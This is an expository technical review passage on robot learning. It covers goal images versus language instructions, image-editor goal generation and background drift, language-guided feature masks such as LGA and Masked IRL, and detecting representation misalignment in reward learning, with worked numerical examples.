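Subtracting the current view from the goal image made a large difference. On four simulated tasks, a policy called CogACT averaged 51.3% success without goal images, 57.5% when the goal image was added without subtraction, and 67.7% with subtraction. The editor makes the goal image from the robot's own view, so the two images have roughly the same lighting, and subtracting one from the other should remove most of it. On a real robot, the method raised success in dim light from 33.3% to 51.7% on one task and from 23.3% to 36.7% on another, although it also helped in normal light.

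π0.7 learned from prompts that could include an instruction, pictures of the near future, or both. Ai and colleagues put the pictures in only 25% of the training examples, because predicting the next action becomes much easier when the policy can see where the arm will be. In 30% of the examples with pictures, they left out the instruction for the current step. On unusual instructions such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", π0.7 did better with generated pictures than without them.

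Removing one input at a time shows how much each contributes. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026), a study of goal-image generators, reports this test for two policies and also cites results from MUTEX, a 2023 policy. The table shows success on single-step tasks.

| Policy | Image and text | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-MG, generated goal images | 73.1% | not reported | 59.0% |
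| Octo, true goal images | 50.1% | 36.2% | not reported |
| MUTEX | 59.2% | 61.6% | 50.1% |

The image helped both policies with a text-only result, while the text helped Octo but not MUTEX. These figures depend on how each policy learned to use its inputs. For example, GR-MG's score with text alone doesn't show how well a policy designed only for text would do.

Goal images may help most in unfamiliar scenes. *CoT-WAM* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model passes its plan to a second network that predicts images and chooses actions. Removing the part that handles visual goals reduced the success rate by 1.2 percentage points on the LIBERO benchmark, but by about 5 points on a version with altered scenes.

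### Turning the instruction into a picture

A policy that accepts only goal images can also follow instructions if a program can draw the finished scene from each instruction. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version of this in simulation. One network turned an instruction such as "move blue puck onto landmark" into the embedding of a goal image, and a second network moved the arm towards that goal. The system placed the pucks more accurately than one with the same two-level design that was given the pucks' true positions. But one task had only 15 possible instructions and the other had 22.

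Current systems can use general image editors, which accept almost any instruction. Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether the best-looking pictures make the best goals. They gave pictures from nine generators to two existing policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop environment. They kept the policies fixed, so differences in success came from the pictures.

The researchers also developed a method called SGE-Goal, which makes a goal image in three steps.

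1. Existing object detectors mark where the relevant object is in the current view.
2. A trained network marks where the object should end up.
3. An image editor draws the finished scene using both marks. Its training penalises changes outside the marked areas.

The table compares two small open editors, both trained using this method, to other sources of goal images. Photorealism is the researchers' own automated score, and higher is better.

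| Source of the goal image | Photorealism | GR-MG, one step | GR-MG, five steps | GHIL-Glue, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True final image | – | 73.6% | not tested | 39.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with SGE-Goal | 0.43 | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| FLUX.2 klein with SGE-Goal | 0.22 | 71.8% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.69 | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.66 | 60.2% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
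| FLUX.1 Kontext, unmodified | 0.40 | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 each came first on one of two tests of editing quality, but policies succeeded less often with either of them than with the smaller editors trained with SGE-Goal. On single-step tasks, the two policies ranked the nine generators in the same order, except that one neighbouring pair was swapped. This gives a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings, so the ranking doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one policy.

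Chatterjee and colleagues then compared the generators' scores on individual aspects of quality with GR-MG's success on single-step tasks. Success had a rank correlation of 0.98 with whether the picture changed the right object, 0.92 with whether the object ended up in the right state, and 0.03 with photorealism. For example, if the mug belongs on coaster 3, a slightly blurred picture of it there is a better goal than a perfect-looking picture of it on coaster 2.

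The two SGE-Goal editors had trained on recordings from CALVIN and the commercial editors presumably had not, but this difference doesn't explain the whole advantage. When the researchers trained FLUX.1 Kontext on the same recordings without the marks, GR-MG's success rate was 50.7%, almost the same as with the unmodified editor.

The results were less clear on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict success on real robots. Gemini 3 Pro Image had the highest success rate, 12.5%, ahead of the SGE-Goal editors at 10.4% and 8.3%. Each generator had 96 trials, so these rates mean 12, 10 and 8 successes, too few to establish which is best.

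### How the background drifts

For a task with several steps, the editor draws the result of the first step, then edits that picture to show the result of the second, and so on. Accidental changes accumulate along the way, which is called *background drift*. Suppose the owner's instruction has five steps, none involving the plate, but each edit shifts the plate 1 cm to the right. The last picture then shows the plate 5 cm from its real position. The editor may also change the colour of the table or add an object. A policy that matches the whole picture will treat these changes as part of the goal.

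Drift helps explain the scores for five steps. If Gemini 3 Pro Image had an independent 63.3% chance of success at each step, it would get all five right about 10% of the time, but it did so only 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the better SGE-Goal editor gives 21%, but that editor reached 30.9%, which suggests that its errors didn't build up. Taking a new camera picture before each edit would stop earlier drawing errors from carrying over, although the editor could still make new ones. π0.7 does something similar, generating new pictures from the current view at least every four seconds or so.

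SGE-Goal still makes mistakes about objects and relations. In one case, the instruction was to put a fork to the left of a pot, and the method marked a place on top of the pot. In another, it selected a yellow pepper instead of the target, a yellow duck hidden in a box.

A generated picture also can't contain more information about the owner's wishes than the instruction does. If the owner says "put the mug on a coaster", the editor has to choose one of the four coasters, and the robot will treat that choice as the goal. The editor can add general knowledge, such as that mugs usually stand upright. But only the owner knows that they prefer coaster 3. They can convey this by checking the picture before the robot moves or by taking a photograph instead.

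### When the words and the picture disagree

Suppose the owner asks for the mug on coaster 2 but sends a photograph with the mug on coaster 3. Which input a policy follows depends on its training. Chatterjee and colleagues trained Octo with either the instruction or the goal image in each example, so it never had to combine the two. With images alone, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher with the best of the nine generators than with the worst. Adding a correct instruction reduced this gap to 4 points, so the pictures then had little effect on the policy.

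The policies in the experiments by Fang and colleagues relied much more on the goal image. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a policy called OpenVLA succeeded in 84.7% of trials without a goal image and 89.5% with a generated one. With degraded goal images, success fell to 50.4%, well below the rate with no image, even though the instructions were still correct.

Instructions can also conflict with what the current scene suggests. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports more than 21,000 simulated trials, some of which gave a policy the instruction for a different task. The policy followed the instruction when the scene allowed ten different tasks, but ignored it when the object layout had predicted the task in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that blank instructions hardly affected the same policy on one group of tasks. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without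 instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

Newer policies can overcome some of these habits. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed. It did this much better than its predecessors. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot put a cup into a shoebox when told to, although a shoe lay beside it. When the instruction changed, earlier versions of the model had often continued with whatever action the scene suggested.

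The owner may have misspoken, so following the words is not always right. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a robot can weigh them with Bayes' rule. Suppose the owner names the wrong coaster 2% of the time and sends an outdated photograph 10% of the time, with the three wrong coasters equally likely in each case. If all four coasters are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of coaster 2 over the one in the photograph are (0.98 × 0.10)/(0.02 × 0.90), or about 5 to 1. The robot could act on these odds, or ask the owner if a mistake would be serious.

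The instruction and the goal image can also differ without conflicting. A robot can satisfy the request "Put the mug on coaster 2, and otherwise copy the picture" by following the instruction for the features it mentions and the image for everything else.

### Ambiguous instructions

Words can be ambiguous too, so adding an instruction may just add a second thing to misinterpret. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) found evidence of this when it tested whether the language models inside three robot policies correctly interpreted ten spatial goals, each worded in two ways. One model interpreted all ten correctly when the instruction first named the object to be moved, but only four when it first named the reference object. In one case, it interpreted "right" as "left" in an instruction to put the mustard to the right of a box. A larger model interpreted every instruction correctly in both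 wordings, but made some errors when it also received camera images. Larger models may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

The instructions in robot training data are also much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech, as *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) points out. A person might describe an outcome, such as all the yellow objects being in the left bin, without listing the movements that would achieve it. When several similar objects are in view, a person using only words has to find a description that fits just one of them. *DeicticVLA* (2026) makes this easier by letting the person indicate the object in the camera image.

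Either-or instructions cause a different problem. *CompCPZ* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "place the cup near the red plate or the blue plate". A policy that averages the two possibilities may put the cup halfway between the plates, where it is near neither. The paper's method keeps the two acceptable regions separate. A goal image would avoid the midpoint but couldn't show that either plate is acceptable, which matters if something is blocking one of them.

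The objection is weaker when the two inputs are ambiguous in different ways. Suppose there are two mugs on the table, and the owner says "move the mug" and sends a photograph in which only the blue mug and the plate have moved. The instruction doesn't identify the mug, and the photograph doesn't show whether moving the plate is part of the task. Together they single out the blue mug. If both mugs had moved in the photograph, the two inputs would not determine which mug the owner meant.

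## Using language to find the relevant features

A policy that receives an instruction still has to learn from its training data which features are relevant to that instruction. A language model can identify these features before the robot starts learning. The model has been trained on a lot of text about mugs, lamps and spilled coffee, so it can usually infer that "put the mug on coaster 3" concerns the mug's position and not the lamp setting.

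### Removing features before learning starts

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this idea called language-guided abstraction (LGA), which simplifies each camera frame in three steps.

1. Image-recognition programs find the objects in the frame and describe them in words, such as "orange" or "drill".
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, reads the instruction and decides for each kind of object and each colour whether it could be relevant.
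3. A program turns the chosen features back into a picture, in which the pixels of relevant objects are ones and all other pixels are zeros.

The robot then learns to imitate demonstrations using only the simplified picture, and never receives the instruction. If it has practised fetching a tomato and an apple, it can respond to "Bring me a fruit" even if it has never seen that wording, because the language model turns the new instruction into a familiar kind of picture.

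In simulation, a robot arm had to move, rotate or sweep objects of 29 kinds, in 81 colours or textures. The instructions included phrases such as "something to drink water out of". With 10 to 50 demonstrations per task, LGA consistently succeeded more often than ordinary imitation with instructions. It did about as well when GPT-4 chose the features as when 18 people chose them by hand, which took significantly longer. However, the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. On a real legged robot, other programs had to supply them, and most failures came from objects that these programs found but couldn't describe properly.

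Removing features is risky because if the language model leaves out a pan that the robot has to sweep around, the robot can't see the pan. In an earlier version of the work, Peng and colleagues therefore gave the policy the original picture as well, which protects against omissions but lets the policy use nuisance features again. In the later experiments, both versions handled new textures and distractors better than ordinary imitation did.

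### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

The language model is limited to what the person says, and people often leave preferences unstated. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers these preferences from changes in behaviour. In one example, a person steers a robot to "throw away the can". When a shirt is on the floor, the person drives straight over it, but when a drill is there, the person goes around it. The instruction mentions neither object, so LGA removes both and can't account for the different paths.

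The extended method searches for pairs of demonstrations like this, whose paths clearly differ but whose simplified pictures are the same. It prompts the language model with the contents of each scene to list preferences that could explain the change, with a probability for each. If the most likely preference is "avoid electronics", the model selects the features again based on that preference. The real robot learned to go around a laptop after seeing only demonstrations with a drill.

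If no explanation stands out, the robot asks the person. It measures its uncertainty as the entropy of the explanations' probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Three explanations with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.57. The researchers set the threshold at 1, so the robot would act on the first set and ask about the second.

The method was tested without questions on nine simulated tasks with preferences most people share, such as sweeping food around a hot stove. It tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation, but the improvement was statistically significant on only four. Because the language model learns only that the behaviour changed, not how, it can infer that the drill matters but not whether the robot should pass it at 10 cm or at a metre.

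### A mask that demonstrations can overrule

Both methods remove a feature completely once the language model has rejected it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's choice as advice instead. Its method, masked inverse reinforcement learning, learns a reward function *r*(*s* | ℓ), where *s* is the state and ℓ the instruction, from demonstrations that come with instructions. It assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational. A single network learns the rewards for many preferences.

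The network first computes γ ⊙ *s* + β, where the lists γ and β depend on the instruction. If the entry of γ for the laptop's position is zero, that position has no effect on the result. The network could therefore learn its own relevance mask from the words, but a few demonstrations rarely provide enough evidence. A reward network trained only this way, which the researchers call language-conditioned reward learning, often learns accidental patterns.

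Masked IRL asks GPT-4o for a relevance mask *m* for each instruction and adds a penalty to the training loss:

*L*_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) · |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − *r*(*s* | ℓ)|,

where *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the state *s* with a random number between 0 and 1 added to entry *j* alone. For relevant entries, 1 − *m*ⱼ is zero, so the penalty applies only when an entry marked irrelevant changes the reward. Suppose the instruction concerns the mug, but the learned reward rises by 0.6 for every unit of lamp brightness. Adding 0.5 to the brightness changes the reward by 0.3, so the penalty for that state is 0.3. Training can remove it by making the reward ignore the lamp.

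The full loss is *L*_IRL + λ*L*_mask. The first term is low when the reward makes the demonstrations probable, and λ sets the weight of the mask term. Because the mask is a weighted term in the loss, the method can tolerate a wrong mask. Suppose GPT-4o mistakenly marks the mug's position as irrelevant, and every demonstration puts the mug on coaster 3. If a program instead deletes the position, the reward can't distinguish the coasters, and coaster 3 keeps a probability of 25% no matter how many demonstrations follow.

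With the penalty, the reward can still use the position at a cost. Let coaster 3 have a reward of *w* and the others 0, and suppose the penalty adds 0.2*w* to the loss per demonstration. The loss per demonstration is then

ln(1 + 3e⁻ʷ) + 0.2*w*,

which is lowest at *w* ≈ 2.5, where coaster 3 has a probability of 80%. The robot learns the right coaster but is less certain of it than it should be. If the penalty were 0.75*w* or more, the best value of *w* would be 0, and the mistake would do as much harm as deletion. A small λ has the opposite drawback. It also lets a real nuisance feature keep some influence if the demonstrations happen to support it.

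### Handing over a mug

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The state has 19 variables: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks the gripper and laptop positions and gives every other variable a zero.

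The researchers simulated people who cared about up to five things: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one in which nothing matters. The researchers then measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two trajectories a higher score.

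Masked IRL reached the same accuracy as language-conditioned reward learning with up to 4.7 times less data. Deleting the variables marked irrelevant also beat the language-conditioned method when the masks were correct, but it performed poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks, especially when there were many demonstrations. This fits the coaster example, since more demonstrations can't restore a deleted variable. Masked IRL kept its advantage with the same imperfect masks.

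For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then tested each learned reward on new preferences by using it to choose from a set of recorded trajectories. They measured *regret*, the amount of true reward lost compared with the best possible choice. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than the language-conditioned method's. With correct masks it was 59.4% lower, so errors in GPT-4o's masks increased regret. These figures measure how well the learned reward ranks recorded trajectories, not how often a robot completes a handover.

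### Working out what "Stay away" means

An ambiguous instruction can produce the wrong mask. For example, "Stay away" doesn't identify an object, and "Table" doesn't specify whether the robot should approach or avoid it. Hwang and colleagues resolve such commands by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar comparison between the demonstration and the robot's own best attempt.

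Suppose the shortest path passes 5 cm from the laptop and 60 cm from the person, while the demonstrated path passes 30 cm from the laptop and 60 cm from the person. The detour adds distance only from the laptop, so "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-5 makes this comparison from the recorded positions and rewrites the command, and GPT-4o then writes the mask. Zandonati and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to infer goals. If the shortest path already avoids everything, there is no detour to interpret.

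The test used six simple preferences, each to stay either close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. In the results table, precision is the share of marked variables that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask marked. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
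| Vague, then rewritten | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

With a vague command, the language model included most of the relevant variables, but nearly half of those it marked were irrelevant. Rewriting the command removed many of the irrelevant variables but slightly lowered recall, perhaps because a command rewritten for the wrong object leaves out the right one. Even with clear commands, about a fifth of the marked variables were irrelevant.

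On average, 76.4% of the rewritten commands included the correct meaning. The researchers ran the rewriting five times and trained the reward on the most accurate run, so the later results are somewhat favourable to the method. On new preferences, Masked IRL with rewritten commands had a win rate 21.4% higher than the language-conditioned method with vague commands. That difference reflects both the mask and the rewriting.

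### From named variables to goal images

These results concern demonstrations in which every variable already has a name and a value. A photograph of the kitchen table has no named variable for the mug's position. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the researchers plan to add cameras so that the robot can pick out relevant objects in its surroundings. Using the method with goal images would take several more steps.

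The robot would first need to find the named objects in both the goal image and the current view. *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) does this for camera frames, using a program that outlines objects from typed names. It then fills in the robot and the target with fixed colours and paints everything else black. Lighting has no effect as long as the outlines stay the same, but an object disappears from the image if its outline is missing. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) instead gives the outlines to the encoder as hints and keeps every pixel, and *DIVA* (2026) reduces the influence of less relevant parts of the picture without deleting them. These two methods more closely resemble Masked IRL's penalty, though they work on the robot's current view and not on a goal image.

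The penalty also needs a way to change one feature at a time. Adding a random number to the lamp's brightness is easy when brightness is a variable. In a photograph, the lamp affects nearly every pixel, so a program would have to redraw the scene under different lighting without moving the mug. This would be a form of data augmentation in which the language model, instead of the designer, chooses what to alter for each task. The image editors that Chatterjee and colleagues tested sometimes changed the wrong object, which would teach the robot to ignore something that matters.

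A single photograph also contains no path to compare with the shortest one. The closest substitute is a picture of the table before the owner prepared it. If the owner says "like this" and only the mug has moved, the change suggests what the words refer to. But as with GRIF, the change can't show that something must stay where it is.

With these additions, the robot could compare the two scenes using the language model's mask and the masked distance of Vélez García and colleagues.

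### When the person's preference is unusual

The language model's choices reflect what people usually want, which can be useful when a task involves new objects. The method in *Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time Rewards* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) compares demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scene to infer a purpose, such as "store valuables", and then uses a language model to choose which new objects fit it. After demonstrations with a diamond ring, for example, it should put a laptop in the drawer but not a paper ring. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the method predicted people's preferences better than methods that compared objects by appearance or by name.

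But suppose the paper ring was a present from the owner's daughter, and the owner values it more than the laptop. The robot would leave it on the table, and nothing in the word "valuables" would reveal the mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) acknowledges that a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Peng, Bobu and colleagues add that internet text isn't a representative sample of human preferences worldwide.

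Asking a person when the model is uncertain solves part of the problem. In tests with personal preferences, such as a favourite food, the language model's entropy was higher than for common preferences, and asking people led to more successful policies than guessing. But entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across its explanations, not whether any of them is right. Suppose the person went around the drill because it was borrowed. The model might still give "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.8, which puts the entropy below the threshold, so the robot wouldn't ask. It would then avoid the owner's old laptop and drive over a borrowed book.

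Examples can correct a robot's mistaken expectation if the robot treats that expectation as a probability. Suppose the robot uses common sense to estimate only a 1% chance that the lamp matters, but this owner does want it on bright. If the owner's photographs are random draws from the goal set, each one after the first multiplies the odds by four, as in the earlier calculation. Five photographs raise the odds from 1:99 to 256:99, or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the lamp. If a mask deletes the lamp instead, the chance is zero from the start and no number of photographs can raise it.

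The owner can also correct the mask directly. One version of LGA shows people the language model's list of features and lets them add or remove entries, which is quicker than writing the list from scratch. This helps only if the missing feature is among the task's variables. None of the 19 variables in the handover task records how full the mug is, so no mask could make the robot move more slowly with a full one.

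## When the robot lacks the feature the person cares about

If a robot has no feature for how full the mug is, it can't represent a goal that depends on fullness, so more examples only help it choose among wrong goals. This is a case of *representation misalignment*, a mismatch between the features a robot uses and those the person cares about.

A robot can lack a feature even when it has the data to compute it. For example, its camera may show a laptop in every frame, but no part of its program calculates the distance to the laptop from those frames. Teaching can add that feature. But if the camera sees an opaque mug only from the side, no teaching will enable the robot to judge how full the mug is.

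### Measuring the mismatch

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, ask four things of a robot's representation. It should capture everything that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't, take little effort to teach, and be open to inspection. They write φ_H for the function that turns what the person observes into the features the person judges by, and φ_R for the robot's equivalent. The alignment between the two is

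ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(*o*_R) − φ_H(*o*_H)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R),

where *o*_R and *o*_H are what the robot and the person observe of the same situation, and the sum runs over all situations. The matrix F estimates the person's features as weighted sums of the robot's, so the first term measures how much the robot's features miss. The second term subtracts λ for every feature the robot uses, which discourages irrelevant ones. Allowing only weighted sums stands for ease of teaching, because a more complicated conversion would take many more labelled examples to learn. The formula leaves out the fourth property, but a robot that can estimate the person's features can also show the person situations labelled with its estimates.

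Suppose a robot arm carries coffee past a person and a laptop, and can take one of three paths.

| Path | Distance from the person | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The owner cares only about the laptop, but the robot measures only the distance from the person. At best, it can multiply that distance by 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 3.86 over the three paths. With λ = 0.1, its alignment score is −3.96. A robot measuring both distances would score −0.2, and one measuring only the distance from the laptop would score −0.1. A robot using 97 raw measurements would score −9.7 even if one of them was the distance from the laptop, so the ranking depends heavily on the designer's choice of λ.

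Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that every kind of representation involves a trade-off. Raw camera images show the laptop, but learning from them requires a lot of varied data. A short list of hand-written features is easy to inspect but probably omits something. A learned embedding is compact, but its training may have discarded information about the laptop.

### Why a careful choice can look random

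The owner guides the arm along path B to protect the laptop. Under the noisily rational model, the robot assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(*w* × distance from the person), and looks for the weight *w* that best explains the choice. The probability of B is

P(B) = e²ʷ / (eʷ + e²ʷ + e³ʷ) = 1 / (e⁻ʷ + 1 + eʷ).

A positive weight makes C the most probable path, and a negative weight makes A the most probable. The denominator is smallest at *w* = 0, where it equals 3, so no weight gives B a probability above one third. The robot's best explanation is therefore *w* = 0, which means that the owner chose at random.

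This is a useful sign if the robot also estimates how reliable the owner is. Let *w* = βθ, where β is the owner's reliability and θ is +1 if the owner wants distance from the person and −1 if the owner wants closeness. For either value of θ, the probability of B is 33% at β = 0 (random behaviour), 24% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A single choice of B is about 50 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 5. It is only 1.4 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 1, but ten such choices are 22 times as likely. Someone who has steered around a laptop ten times is not behaving randomly, so the robot has reason to doubt its own list of features.

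The sign disappears if path B is also the furthest from the person. Suppose B is at a distance of 3 and C at 2. With θ = +1 and β = 5, the probability of B is 99%. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for both values of θ and all three values of β, then after three choices of B it assigns a 94% probability to the owner wanting distance from the person. The error only shows when the laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the table, and the robot carries the coffee over the laptop to avoid the person.

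The alignment score can hide the error in the same way. The score improves from −3.96 to −0.81 when calculated over these three paths alone, even though the robot still doesn't measure the distance from the laptop. The error shows up only in situations where the two distances differ.

### Detecting a missing feature

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used low apparent rationality as a practical test for a missing feature. Their program keeps a joint probability for every combination of feature weights θ and reliability β, and updates it after each demonstration. It fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling θ and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask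 for clarification, or ignore the input.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the motion and for the cup's distance from the table and the laptop, but none for its distance from the person. The researchers ran four tests.

- **Avoiding the laptop:** Ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high β.
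- **Avoiding the person's body:** The probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The robot had correctly failed to find an explanation.
- **Avoiding the body from another starting point:** Some paths now kept clear of the laptop as well. From one of these, the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop.
- **Staying close to the table:** The robot had this feature, but a single demonstration didn't clearly identify it. The feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal motion dropped the cup to table height at once, while most people lowered it gradually.

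The third test swaps the two features in the laptop example. Other participants took a short path around their own bodies without avoiding the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low β. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still favored the laptop feature, but with less confidence than in the first test. The fourth test shows that low β can also mean that the robot defines a feature differently than people do, although all 12 demonstrations together did identify the right feature.

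For a push in the middle of a task, the robot needs a faster calculation. It works out the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push *u*, and estimates

β = *k* / [2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)],

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is now the weight on the person's effort. Suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1, and the robot measures only height above the table. Someone pushes the arm 3 units sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have had the same effect on height, so β is 2 / [2(10 − 1)], or 0.11. With only half a unit of sideways movement, β would be 4. The robot changes its weights a lot after an efficient push and hardly at all after an inefficient one.

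In tests with 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting. The lower β when the feature is missing protects the robot from learning something false, but doesn't supply the feature. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot with more features can more easily attribute an input to the wrong one, and so would need more varied input to notice that a feature is missing.

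A similar test works for goal images. Suppose the owner of the kitchen table wants the mug full and doesn't care where anything stands. If all six of the robot's features vary across the photographs, none of the 63 relevance masks fits, so the robot's family of goals is too small. The cause may be a missing feature, but a relation such as "the mug to the left of the plate" can also eliminate every mask. And if the full mug stands on coaster 3 in every photograph, the mask for mug position fits, so the test finds no problem even though the owner doesn't care about position.

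### A missing feature or a misplaced one

A robot may have learned a feature that works only where it was trained. If the laptop always stood in the middle of the table while the robot learned to avoid it, the learned feature may measure distance from the middle of the table instead. When the laptop is somewhere else and the owner pushes the arm away from it, the robot can't explain the push, just as if the feature were missing. A robot that adds a new feature every time this happens will accumulate duplicates, which can produce more accidental patterns.

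*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases by checking whether the push would have made sense with the laptop in its old place. The program measures how far the laptop has moved, shifts the original and corrected paths back by the same amount, and recalculates β for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, the program moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one.

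In the worked example, a simulated arm had learned one feature for a laptop and one for a vase. Both features were zero along the original and corrected paths near the laptop's new position. After the shift, the laptop feature, which is higher near the laptop, was 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The program therefore attached the laptop feature to the laptop.

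This is a demonstration of the calculation, not a user study. The method assumes that each push concerns only one feature. It works best if the robot can tell which object has moved, since otherwise it has to try several shifts. A low β might also come from a poor model of how people choose, and the method doesn't distinguish that from a faulty feature.

### Teaching a feature directly

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, the person can demonstrate that feature instead of the whole task. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduces the *feature trace*, a movement during which the feature's value steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner puts the robot's hand directly over the laptop and then moves it away. The robot assumes that the value is about 1 at the start and about 0 at the end, though the owner can give other values if a full trace is too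 difficult.

A trace contains many comparisons. If it has 20 states, each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one, which gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how a network learns from such pairs with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

P(φ(*s*₁) > φ(*s*₂)) = exp(φ(*s*₁)) / [exp(φ(*s*₁)) + exp(φ(*s*₂))].

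Training raises this probability for every pair in which *s*₁ came first. The trained function φ becomes one of the robot's features, but the traces don't show how much the owner cares about the feature or whether the owner wants more or less of it. The robot still needs corrections or demonstrations to learn both.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes two ways to teach a robot features. In the first, the robot asks for traces when it can't explain a correction. This assumes people know what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable just after they have pushed the arm. In the second, the person teaches every feature in advance, one at a time, and then gives demonstrations that combine them.

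In one measurement by Bobu and colleagues, rewards built on features a person had taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of rewards learned from raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the two errors were about the same. Traces can also confound two features. If the owner always moves the robot's hand away from the laptop and towards the window, "far from the window" decreases along every trace, just as "close to the laptop" does. Traces in several directions would separate the two features.

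### Asking which behaviours are alike

Feature traces require the owner to single out a feature and demonstrate it. In similarity-based implicit representation learning, or *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person answers an easier question by looking at three robot movements and picking the two most alike. In the laptop example, an owner thinking about the laptop would pick A and C, because both pass close to it. But A and C differ most on the robot's only feature, so the answer reveals the misalignment without the owner having to name the laptop.

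SIRL trains an encoder on these answers. If the person picks movements *P*₁ and *P*₂ and leaves out *N*, the loss is

*L* = max(*d*(*P*₁, *P*₂) − *d*(*P*₁, *N*) + α, 0) + max(*d*(*P*₁, *P*₂) − *d*(*P*₂, *N*) + α, 0),

where *d* is the squared distance between embeddings and α is a safety margin. Suppose α is 1, the two similar movements are at a distance of 4, and each is at a distance of 1 from the third. The loss is 4 + 4 = 8. If training brings the similar pair to a distance of 1 and moves the third movement to a distance of 5 from both, the loss is zero. The robot can then learn each person's preferences from comparisons, using the encoder's short embedding instead of the raw measurements.

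The first experiments used simulated people who judged movements by four features, such as distance from the laptop and whether the cup was upright. In the harder test, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a simulated arm. With 100 answers, a robot using SIRL predicted new preferences no better than chance. With 1,000 answers, it did better than robots whose encoders had learned to reconstruct the movements or to predict several people's preferences. An encoder with random weights often did better than encoders trained on preferences, perhaps because the trained encoders had learned accidental patterns that were hard to undo.

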